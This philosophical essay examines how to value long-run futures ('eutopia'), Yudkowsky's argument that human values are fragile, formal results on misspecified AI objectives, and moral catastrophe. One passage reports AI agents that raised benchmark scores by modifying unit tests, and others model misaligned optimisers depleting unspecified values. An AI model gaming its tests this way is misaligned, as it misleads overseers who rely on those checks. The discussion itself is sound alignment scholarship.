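# Eutopia and Its Fragility: Why the Best Achievable Futures May Be Far More Valuable than Merely Good Ones

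## What eutopia means and how the value of a future is measured

Some moral philosophers now use the word "eutopia" to mean a future nearly as good as the best one humanity could realistically reach. The idea belongs to a debate about how much of the value within its reach humanity will achieve in the long run, if it survives. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that even a safe, rich and free civilisation might achieve very little of that value, though many people would guess that it achieves most of it. The essay, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, is part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025).

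Their test case is a society they call the common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures and groups. Science advances without endangering the world. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and artificial minds hardly suffer. Someone asked to picture an ideal society would probably describe something like this. Yet MacAskill thinks the gain in value from today's world to this utopia could be very small compared with the gain from the utopia to the best futures humanity could feasibly reach. One reason is size, since this society stays mostly within one solar system. Another is an older argument that human values are fragile, so that one missing ingredient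 can ruin a whole future. Weighing either reason requires knowing what "a small fraction of the value" means.

### The word and the thresholds

Thomas More coined "utopia" as the name of the imaginary island in his 1516 book. The word combines the Greek *ou* ("not") and *topos* ("place"), and More's first title, *Nusquama*, also meant "no place", as a commentary from Thomas More Studies (2023) notes. "Utopia" also sounds like "eutopia", or "good place", from the Greek *eu* ("good" or "well"). The editions of 1516 to 1518 make this pun in their opening verses, which are attributed to Anemolius, a fictional poet laureate. The last line, in the English of The Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*, is "My name is Eutopie: a place of felicity." Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer "eutopia" as a word for a very good future because "utopia" now suggests something perfect, unique or out of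 reach, and a very good future need not be any of those.

They give it a threshold, along with two neighbouring terms:

- A *best feasible future* is one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go.
- A *eutopia*, or *near-best future*, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
- A *mostly-great future* has at least 50% of that value.

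The percentile means that a best feasible future is about as good as the best of ten thousand futures drawn at random, with likelier futures turning up more often. Such a future could happen with a great deal of luck, so it is a lower standard than the best arrangement of matter that physics allows.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define these probabilities as those an observer would assign if they knew far more than anyone does today but still could not foresee how chaotic processes will turn out. They also keep the benchmark fixed. If it moved with events, anything that improved every possible future would also raise the benchmark, and eutopia would never come closer. People with different moral views will still pick out different futures as the best feasible ones.

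### Measuring with a gamble

A ranking of futures doesn't by itself show whether one is twice as good as another. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking, but so do 300, 2 and 1. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure how far apart the options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. If you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can look for the odds at which you would like a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If the lottery needs a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so it gets 0.75 when Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would get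 4, which is still three quarters of the way up.

Moorhouse and MacAskill do the same with futures, although what they measure is how good a future is on a given moral view, and not how much somebody would like it. Extinction, which they define as the human population going to zero with no morally valuable successor, sits at 0. A best feasible future sits at 1. For any future F in between, look for the chance *p* at which F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. That *p* is the value of F. In symbols, with B for the best feasible future, E for extinction and ~ for "exactly as good as":

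(*p*B, (1 − *p*)E) ~ F ⟺ *v*(F) = *p*

The gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. F is worth the same as the gamble, so its value is also *p*.

Suppose a future F has a value of 0.3. Then F is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction has a value of 0.5, so it is better than a guarantee of F. The same is true for any future with a value below 0.5, and calling the best feasible future more than twice as good as such a future means only that the coin flip is better.

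A table in *Better Futures* gives two illustrative values for the common-sense utopia. On a moral view that limits how much value there can be, the utopia is worth 0.8, which means that getting it for certain is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. On a view with no limit, it is worth 0.0001, so it is only as good as a one-in-10,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Neither figure is an estimate, but the gap between them gives a fair idea of how much the utopia's value depends on the moral view.

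One future can be called twice as good as another only because the scale sets extinction at zero, just as 20 kelvins is twice as hot as 10 kelvins but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. This extinction must be soon and involve little pain, because a violent end would be bad in itself and a gentle decline over a million years would contain a lot of good. Moving from 10% to 20% gains exactly as much as moving from 45% to 55%, so crossing the mostly-great line brings no extra value. Each moral view has its own scale. Two travellers can both rate Bangkok 0.75 even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely thinks it the least bad option. Likewise, the figures 0.8 and 0.0001 don't show which of the two moral views has more at stake.

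The scale also runs below zero, since some futures would be worse than extinction. The value of such a future is measured by a gamble between it and the best feasible future. If the gamble is exactly as good as extinction when the chance of the best future is *q*, the bad future has a value of −*q*/(1 − *q*). If *q* is one half, for example, its value is −1. The same illustrative table includes a view on which the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000, so the gamble would need about a 99.99% chance of the best future to be as good as extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly leave such futures aside. Moorhouse said in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that they did this to keep the argument focused, and that he does not think negative futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

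### Why the measure gives uncomfortable answers

On this definition, anyone who says that a happy, peaceful solar system is only 1% as good as the best feasible future must accept that a 2% chance of that best future, with a 98% chance of extinction, would be better than being certain of the happy solar system. Most people who see this implication will want to withdraw the 1% estimate.

*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a summary of the essay, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of a future about as good as any could be and a nine-in-ten chance that humanity dies out a few centuries from now. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that their own intuitions strongly favor the utopia, but they argue that those intuitions are mistaken, without claiming that this is obvious. The essay argues that if only a narrow range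 of futures is mostly great, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that would be truly wonderful. This second gamble is narrowly better because a eutopia is worth at least 0.9, which makes the gamble worth at least 0.54, while a future that falls short of mostly great is worth less than 0.5.

The wording "hope for" is deliberate. Saying that a gamble is better than a sure thing compares how good the prospects are, but does not imply that anyone ought to take the gamble. A person might think the gamble better and still think it very wrong to run a large risk on behalf of everybody else. MacAskill says that his series does not depend on consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends wholly on how good its outcomes are.

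I expect this to remove some of the discomfort, because part of the shock of the coin flip comes from imagining somebody flipping it. Some discomfort remains because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill concede in a note, rating a tiny chance of a grand future so highly seems intuitively wrong even if nobody acts on it.

### What the measure assumes

The method works only for moral views that satisfy four conditions, the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Each has its critics.

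*Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Without it, A could be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and no assignment of numbers to futures can represent that ordering. The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Larry Temkin disagrees, arguing that different features may matter in different comparisons.

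*Continuity* requires that some probability *p* make the gamble exactly as good as F for certain. Someone who holds that no improvement to a good future is worth any risk of extinction, however small, violates this requirement. She prefers F for certain at every *p* below 100% and the gamble at 100%, so no *p* makes the two equal and F has no value on the scale. The usual reply is that people who reject such a gamble in theory will still cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says about risking one's life for $10.

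*Independence* requires that whatever two gambles have in common should make no difference to which is better. The economist Maurice Allais found that many people's choices break this rule. In one version of his puzzle, they prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Without the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share, many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

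This affects how futures are measured, because the method always compares a certainty with a gamble. Someone might judge a guaranteed common-sense utopia better than a 60% chance of the best feasible future, but judge a 6% chance of the best future better than a 10% chance of the utopia. Every gamble otherwise ends in extinction. The first judgement implies that the utopia is worth more than 60% as much as the best future, and the second implies that it is worth less. A defender of these judgements can say that certainty has value in itself, so choosing the utopia over a 50% chance of the best future does not show that it is at least half as good. On that account, the shock would come largely from the rule for evaluating gambles rather than from the claim about futures.

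*Completeness* requires that of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption" and leave it to further work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out Joseph Raz's classic argument against it. Neither a successful career as a lawyer nor a successful career as a clarinettist seems better than the other. But they don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

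Futures look at least as hard to compare as careers. One future might contain a small civilisation of very long, deep lives, and another a vast civilisation of short, merry lives. It is hard to believe that adding one more festival to the merry one would determine which is better. If some futures are incomparable, there may be no *p* at which the gamble is exactly as good as F. A 20% chance of the best feasible future might be clearly worse than F and a 70% chance clearly better, while at every probability in between the gamble is neither better than F, nor worse, nor equally good. F's value is then a range rather than a single number, and if that range extends to both sides of 0.5, there is no answer to whether F is mostly great.

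Incomparability also makes it hard to compare gambles, as the philosopher Caspar Hare has shown. Suppose that neither of two outcomes, A and B, is better than the other, and that slightly improving one of them wouldn't change this. One action yields a slightly improved A if a coin lands heads and a slightly improved B if it lands tails. Another yields the original B on heads and the original A on tails. The first action looks better, since it guarantees an improved version of either A or B. Yet however the coin lands, its result is no better than the second action's.

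These problems do not rule out measuring the value of futures. Some philosophers think that apparent incomparability is only vagueness in the word "better", so that one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds but it is indeterminate which. *Better Futures* cites work by Erik Carlson showing that certain incomplete views still allow measurement on a ratio scale. But a precise figure for a future's value holds only for someone who accepts all four conditions, or something close to them.

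### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if, on that view, a wide range of futures come close in value to the best, and *fussy* if few do. Their example of an easygoing view is easygoing liberalism. Someone who holds it essentially cares that people get to live the lives they want, and doesn't much mind what they choose. For that person, abundance and freedom are more or less enough, and the common-sense utopia is at least mostly great.

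More exactly, a view is fussy to the extent that it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, and the two authors suggest less than 1% as a rough threshold. This likelihood is based on a reasonable spread of probabilities over how the future could go, assuming that humanity survives and that there is no more serious effort than there is today to bring about the best outcomes *de dicto*. People pursue the best outcomes *de dicto* when they aim at whatever turns out to be best, rather than at some particular thing such as liberty or national glory.

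Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching the best futures to an expedition to an uninhabited island. The crew's chances depend on how large and near the island is, how well they navigate, and whether they can send several boats. Assuming that people try no harder than they do now to reach the best futures isolates the effect of the island's size. Someone can therefore hold a very fussy view and still be hopeful, if she expects people in the future to work out what is best and pursue it. Without that effort, a fussy view implies that survival alone would probably secure less than half of the possible value, which matters to anyone choosing between making the future safer and making it better.

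A future can score low on a fussy view without being bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned of a "missing mood" when people state a future's value as a fraction of the best. He thinks it would be a mistake to picture a future with a tiny fraction of that value as barren and hollow, even though the description makes it sound that way. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might also reach only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. The common-sense utopia would be vastly better than today's world, and its joy, freedom and discovery would be real, even if it scored close to zero.

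## The argument that human values are fragile

Defenders of a fussy moral view need some reason to think that few futures come close to the best. One of the oldest in this debate comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. These goals must also inherit what he calls metamorals, the standards people use when they revise their morals.

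Yudkowsky had in mind a powerful machine with the wrong goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly consider futures that people run, such as the common-sense utopia, so it matters how much of his argument still holds when humans are in charge.

### From many values to an empty future

Yudkowsky did not lay the argument out in steps, and he said that it relied on three quarters of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Roughly, it goes like this:

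1. What makes a future worthwhile has many parts, and they don't reduce to one another.
2. Some of these parts are essential. Without any one of them, a future has almost no value, even if everything else is in place.
3. A powerful agent will sacrifice whatever its goals leave out if doing so gets it slightly more of what they include.
4. Nothing else will put the missing part back, because valuable things appear only when an agent that values them acts to create them.
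5. So if the goals that shape the future leave out an essential part, the future will have almost no value.

*Complexity of Value*, a reference article on the first step, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to want for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. None of these looks like a mere means to another, and many would be hard to define in simple terms. The article claims that nobody could capture the list in a page of computer code, though it concedes that proving this would require first settling what makes anything valuable. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters will reject the first step.

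The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Yudkowsky supports with examples. The best known is boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has nearly all of human morality but lacks this desire. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time.

A made-up example shows why it would. Suppose an experience lasts an hour, its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the mind has *T* hours to fill. If the best experience so far falls short of 100 by *d*, a new one beats it with probability *d*/100, and by *d*/2 on average. One more trial therefore raises the quality of every remaining hour by an average of *d*²/200, but loses about 50 in the hour it takes, because that hour is likely to be merely average. Trials stop being worthwhile once *d* drops below 100/√*T*, which takes about √*T*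 trials. With a billion hours, the mind samples about 32,000 experiences and then replays the best of them for the other 99.997% of the time. With a trillion hours, it explores for only 0.0001% of the time.

By its own standards the mind has done extremely well. Now suppose that each repeat is really worth half as much as the one before. The endless replay is then worth no more than two plays, or about 200 points, and the exploring adds about 1.6 million. A billion hours of new but average experiences would have been worth 50 billion, so the mind has achieved about 0.003% of that.

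The result depends on how fast repeats lose their value. The repetitive future would be worth a fifth as much as the varied one if every repeat kept a tenth of the original value, and twice as much if every repeat kept all of it. So the example is decisive only for people who already think that variety matters a great deal, a belief that the Saturation View develops into a theory.

The calculation also helps answer the common reply that any efficient agent will get bored because exploring is useful. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), one reader pointed out that efficient optimisers do show something like boredom while much of the search space is unexplored. Another asked whether this was like saying that optimisers feel hunger whenever they need to eat to live. An agent that explores only because exploring is useful will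 stop when it is no longer useful, as the mind in the example does after 32,000 hours.

Human boredom is also oddly specific. *Seq Rerun In Praise of Boredom*, a summary of another of Yudkowsky's essays, notes that we don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking but do want to get bored with the same level of a video game. Changing the shade of the pixels doesn't make the level new. An agent might value novelty but still be satisfied with a billion shades of the same thing.

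Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they match reality, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He says he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible.

He doesn't claim that every omission would be fatal. *In Praise of Boredom*, the essay behind that summary, identifies sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would destroy most of the future's expected value. He adds that we might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three. He also thinks that a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and life stories he could never understand would be a success, but that a future reached without human values would be dull.

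The 2011 paper addresses two common first reactions to the problem. Some people propose a simple design that they think would make an advanced AI safe, and others reply that constraining our creations is unnecessary or wrong. Yudkowsky argues that the problem has a solution, but not a simple one. He recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for further reflection. This approach doesn't require anyone to write out all of human morality by hand, but much depends on how well machines can learn it.

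### Three claims that go by one name

People who discuss the fragility of value often run three claims together:

- *Complexity* is the claim that no short description captures what makes a future good.
- *Fragility under optimisation* is the claim that a powerful agent pursuing slightly wrong values will produce a future with little value by the right ones.
- *Worthlessness by default* is the claim that most possible futures contain almost nothing of value unless somebody steers towards it.

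A person can accept any one of these claims without the others. A long novel is complex, but it loses little from a misprint on every page. Pleasure is simple to value, yet an agent with a slightly different idea of pleasure might fill the universe with something a hedonist considers worthless. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be satisfied with a lifeless universe, and so would consider most unsteered futures fine.

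Fragility under optimisation matters most for eutopia, since people will presumably steer the future to some extent. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the closest thing to a formal argument for it in work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose an agent's values agree fairly well with the true values in familiar cases. An extremely powerful agent searches a far larger space, most of it unfamiliar, where the agreement may break down. If it does, we can't infer how good a future really is from the fact that it is the best by the agent's values. We should expect it to be about as good as a future picked at random, which on most views is no good at all.

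Carlsmith does not consider this airtight, and says that much more work is needed on when and why the agreement breaks down. A short calculation shows how much depends on that. Let *u*(*x*) be the true value of a future *x*, let *p*(*x*) be its value according to the agent, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. The agent picks the future *a* that maximises *p*, while the truly best future is *b*. Then:

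*u*(*a*) ≥ *p*(*a*) − ε ≥ *p*(*b*) − ε ≥ *u*(*b*) − 2ε

On a scale where the best future is worth 1, an agent whose values are never off by more than 0.05 will produce a future worth at least 0.9, which is a eutopia, however hard the agent optimises. Errors that seem small can be ruinous only if they are large in cases nobody has checked. The argument therefore depends on whether values that fit familiar situations also fit unfamiliar ones.

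### Other people's values

Nothing in the argument from Goodhart's law is specific to machines. Carlsmith asks how many human beings it condemns, too.

Some of his friends would be happy with a universe that repeats the best experience forever, or one in which people live inside experience machines. According to Yudkowsky, those values destroy everything worthwhile. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, think in similar ways to negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering, and the two groups read the same blogs. Yet with complete control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians could split into factions that define the best pleasure slightly differently, each regarding the others' universe as wasted.

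Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on why this happens. Alexander says every moral system agrees that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people fitted all of them to the same everyday cases. Outside those cases the systems diverge, like train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and end up on opposite sides of the map.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. If any difference in values is fatal, you should trust nobody but yourself with the future, and not even yourself next year, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values a little. Carlsmith does not accept this, and thinks a great many people would do far better than a machine that makes paperclips, Yudkowsky's standard example of an AI with a worthless goal. But he thinks the premises lead toward that conclusion, and that anyone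 who wants to avoid it has to say which of them to weaken.

Those who apply the fragility argument to machines but not to people usually predict that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Humans have much more in common with each other than with machines, including their bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough. Yudkowsky himself argues that reality corrects an agent's false predictions but not its goals, so reflection can lead different agents to different goals. If that is true of machines, it is hard to see why it would not be true of people. Many human desires are also partly selfish. If Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, they could agree on every fact and still want different futures.

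This is a problem for the argument either way. If small differences between people would not ruin the future, then some differences between people and machines might not ruin it either. If small differences would ruin it, then a future run by humans could fall far short of the best on nearly everybody's view, which is much closer to what Moorhouse and MacAskill claim. A future can be clearly better than one full of paperclips and still be worth only 0.01 on their scale.

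### A budget that drains what the goal leaves out

The third step of the argument, that a powerful agent sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out, has a mathematical version. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about *L* features of the world and gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. The person's utility, *U*, rises with every feature, but a constraint, such as limited resources, prevents all the features from rising at once. The robot keeps improving its score on the goal until it reaches the maximum, or forever if there is none.

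Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is short. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise a feature that is in the goal, so the process would not have settled down.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about four things, namely advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, the quality of engagement and the diversity of content are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer puts only revenue and engagement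 into the goal. Suppose that they start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that none of the four can fall below zero. The robot might then take the system through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Nearly finished | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
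| Finished | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Pursuing the goal first raises utility from 16 to 20, the highest level the budget allows, but then utility starts to fall. In the final stage, the robot raises its score by 1% and destroys almost 12% of the remaining utility. An agent that stopped a little short of the maximum score would have done much less harm.

The loss is still modest, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where a missing feature can fall much further. For any level of utility, however terrible, optimising the goal will eventually drive utility to that level or lower if the feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal of the kind studied, provided that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one common reason this condition would hold.

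To see what the proviso does, suppose a robot controls a budget of 10 units, split between two goods. Its goal includes only the first good, and the second can go below zero, as well-being does when people suffer. If each unit of either good is always worth 1, the robot moves everything into the first good and the total value stays at 10. Omitting the second good does no harm in this case because the goods are perfect substitutes.

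Now suppose that *n* units of either good are worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra unit adds half as much as the one before. An even split of the 10 units is worth about 1.94, while putting all 10 into the first good is worth about 1.00. If the robot can push the second good down to −5 to raise the first to 15, the total is about −30. If it pushes the second down to −10 to raise the first to 20, the total is about −1,022.

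These numbers only partly fit Yudkowsky's conclusion. If the value of the missing good can fall far below zero, the future is much worse than an empty universe. If it can fall only to zero, the future keeps just over half its value, enough to count as mostly great. In neither case does leaving out one good reduce an otherwise wonderful future to zero value. That would happen only if the omission cancelled the value of the other goods, as it would if their values were multiplied instead of added. The theorem supports the claim that powerful agents deplete the goods their objectives leave out, but it doesn't show that any part of human value is essential in Yudkowsky's sense.

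Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are ways to avoid this problem. If the robot must leave the missing features exactly as they were, the designer can choose a goal for which every gain in the robot's score is an equal gain in utility. But nobody knows how to make a robot leave a long list of things unchanged when nobody has written the list down.

The other solution is to keep changing the goal, so that at each point it targets the features that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, these are revenue and engagement at the start, so the designer's goal was right only until the balanced stage. This method guarantees improvement for a while if the robot neither wastes resources nor changes the world faster than people can respond. Combining both methods leads to the best possible state. A society that can notice what it has neglected and change its goals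 is therefore in a much better position than a machine with a fixed goal.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information it would take to avoid the problem by specifying the goal accurately enough at the start. Their theorem depends on the assumption that pursuing an arbitrary goal very competently leads to a future worth close to zero, while acting at random preserves most of what exists today. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a robot with superhuman abilities and a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

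For a highly capable agent to reach at least a safe level of value *V*, they prove that its goal must contain at least this many bits of information about what people really want:

(1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *w*)

Here *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number *w* is slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and *D* is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The factor 1/*p* appears because the goal must identify many safe outcomes, in case most are unattainable.

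If *V* = 0.5, *w* = 0.001 and *p* = one in a million, then *D* is about 4 bits and the goal needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. But for an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The formula is compatible with both estimates, and which is right depends on how rare good outcomes are.

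It also depends on how much an agent can learn about one outcome from another. The main theorem assumes the agent can learn nothing this way, so each outcome's value is a separate fact. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed could still be enormous in that case, and they leave more realistic kinds of learning to future work. They also prove that even a goal that contains very little information can improve on random behaviour if something limits how hard the agent pursues it.

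### Whether learned values are close enough

The researcher Katja Grace thinks that the famous examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, she argues that the same reasoning would make human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the faces they produce look odd. Similarly, a machine that learned human values from examples might get many small things slightly wrong without losing anything as large as boredom or consciousness.

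Grace's analogy seems right about learning, but it leaves out optimisation. A program that generates faces is designed to produce typical ones, whereas searching for the image that a recognition program rates most highly may produce something quite different. One study that Marklund and colleagues cite found that deep neural networks can assign high confidence to images no person would recognise. The analogy is reassuring about agents that behave roughly as people do in roughly familiar circumstances, but less so about an agent that searches every possible future for the one that best fits what it has learned.

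Something similar already happens with AI systems on a small scale. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that raised their benchmark scores by modifying unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. Passing the tests is good evidence that the code works only if the agent hasn't changed them.

That fits the earlier calculation, in which the danger came from errors in cases nobody had checked. But an agent that tampers with its tests is trying to finish one task, not choosing among whole futures, so these reports don't show what would happen at the extremes.

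Part of the disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky may come from the word "fragile". A vase is fragile if a small knock breaks it, but it is much less clear what counts as a small change in values. Yudkowsky imagined an exact description of worthwhile happiness, 1,000 bytes long, and predicted that its value would fall quickly as the bytes changed. But changing one byte of a description may delete an entire idea, while growing up in a different country changes many habits of judgement and removes almost no ideas.

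Fragility measures how much is lost for a given change in values, and it depends on the starting point and on what happens afterwards. Human values could be very fragile if change is measured by edits to a text describing them, but quite robust if it is measured by differences in upbringing. For eutopia, the relevant distance is between the values people hold now, or will hold after reflection, and whichever values are correct. Nobody has a good measure of that distance, and Yudkowsky's examples provide little evidence about it because they all involve removing something large and obvious.

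### Strange successors

Robin Hanson, the economist associated with *Overcoming Bias*, told Yudkowsky that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with the conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values instead of others. Yudkowsky replied that we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us, so the path is bound to look lucky.

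Hanson has since broadened the complaint. As Carlsmith describes it, he accuses people who worry about AI of treating AIs as outsiders and of wanting too much control over the values that shape the future. He points out that our own distant descendants will probably have values we would find alien, and that most people don't regard that as a catastrophe.

Others hope for a "worthy successor", a civilisation of machines good enough that humanity should be glad to hand over the future to it. One reader who replied to Carlsmith made a similar point, arguing that the extinction of the Neanderthals is hardly evidence that the world took a much worse path. On this view, what matters is whether there are still beings who want to increase welfare and are able to, whatever they are made of.

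Yudkowsky could accept much of this. He argues that wanting a future full of varied minds is itself a human value, and that a paperclip maximiser doesn't share it. Anyone who speaks of a worthy successor has some standard of worth in mind, and a successor would be unlikely to meet that standard by accident. So the disagreement is about how broad the standard should be and how often other minds would meet it.

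On this second point, Yudkowsky's own estimates are more optimistic than his thesis. He rated the probability that an intelligent alien species would feel something like pleasure and pain as high, that it would have something like human boredom as medium, and that it would have a sense of humour as low. For a paperclip maximiser that people had created by mistake, he rated the same three probabilities as medium, low and low. Aliens would have inherited nothing from human morality, so if they have a medium chance of sharing one of the three qualities he considers most important, it seems too strong to say that any future without that inheritance will contain almost nothing of worth. The thesis is more plausible for machines with arbitrary goals than for all non-human minds.

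### Many agents instead of one

Yudkowsky's examples involve a single mind controlling the whole future. Power has usually been divided, however, and people with rivals can rarely pursue any goal to its extreme. Carlsmith observes that, partly because of checks and balances, humans have never had to find out what each of them would do as an all-powerful dictator. He suggests that much of the apparent problem with values is actually a problem with the balance of power.

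Division might help by keeping everyone away from the extremes. In the recommendation system example, gaining the last 1% of the robot's score caused a large share of the damage, and rivals might well have stopped it before that point. But an agent with rivals still picks the best option available to it, and there is no general reason why rivals would remove only the harmful options.

Many agents could also end up acting like one. If they can make binding agreements, they may do best by merging their aims into a single compromise and pursuing it together. Or they may divide the universe and each optimise its own share. If one wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, the outcome is more varied than a universe of paperclips, but not obviously much better. Having several agents helps only if some of them care about the right things, or if their interactions produce something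 valuable that none of them was aiming for.

Another reader who replied to Carlsmith was more hopeful, based on the example of population growth. Every new person has somewhat different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of power. If that made everyone else worse off, people would be better off on a planet of 800 million than on one of 8 billion, which the reader doubted. People with different aims trade, invent things and learn from one another. The reader added that the details matter a lot, and that warlike AIs, or AIs that formed a coalition against humans, could be very bad for people.

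Agents might also care a little about what others want. If each set aside 1% of its resources for other people's values, someone whose idea of a good future needs only modest space and energy could get nearly everything she wants. But someone who thinks that twice the resources make a future twice as good would get about 1% of what was possible.

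## Moral mistakes that could spoil an abundant future

People can do great wrong while believing they are doing right. The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that liberal Western societies are probably doing this now. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), happens on a large scale, and involves many members of society. American slavery meets all three conditions. It involved many people who never owned slaves, because they bought what slaves produced.

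One of Williams's arguments is that nearly every past society had some horrifying practice that its respectable members thought acceptable. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own generation's parents did not.

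A sceptic can reply that history would look the same if moral values merely drifted. Any society that judges its ancestors by its own values will find fault with them, whether or not its values are better. Williams addresses his argument to people who already believe in moral facts, and it is much less persuasive to anyone else.

Williams also argues from probability rather than history. Suppose that, for each of 15 practices, you are 95% confident it is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe. Williams considers these figures conservative, partly because many possible errors exclude one another; for example, we cannot punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance of a catastrophe would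 rise to 75%. But errors can also occur together. If the 15 judgements were all right or all wrong depending on a single belief about who matters morally, the chance would be only 5%.

It is also hard to find a safe position on who matters. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, the United States has allowed the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If pigs are a hundredth as conscious as people, and killing is wrong in proportion to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is about as bad as a million murders. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, American culture may have led about a million women a year to take on life-changing burdens for no good reason, by teaching them that they ought to raise the babies they conceived by accident. Williams also allows for errors that hardly anyone has considered, such as overlooking that the two halves of each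 human brain might house separate minds, one of which takes orders from the other.

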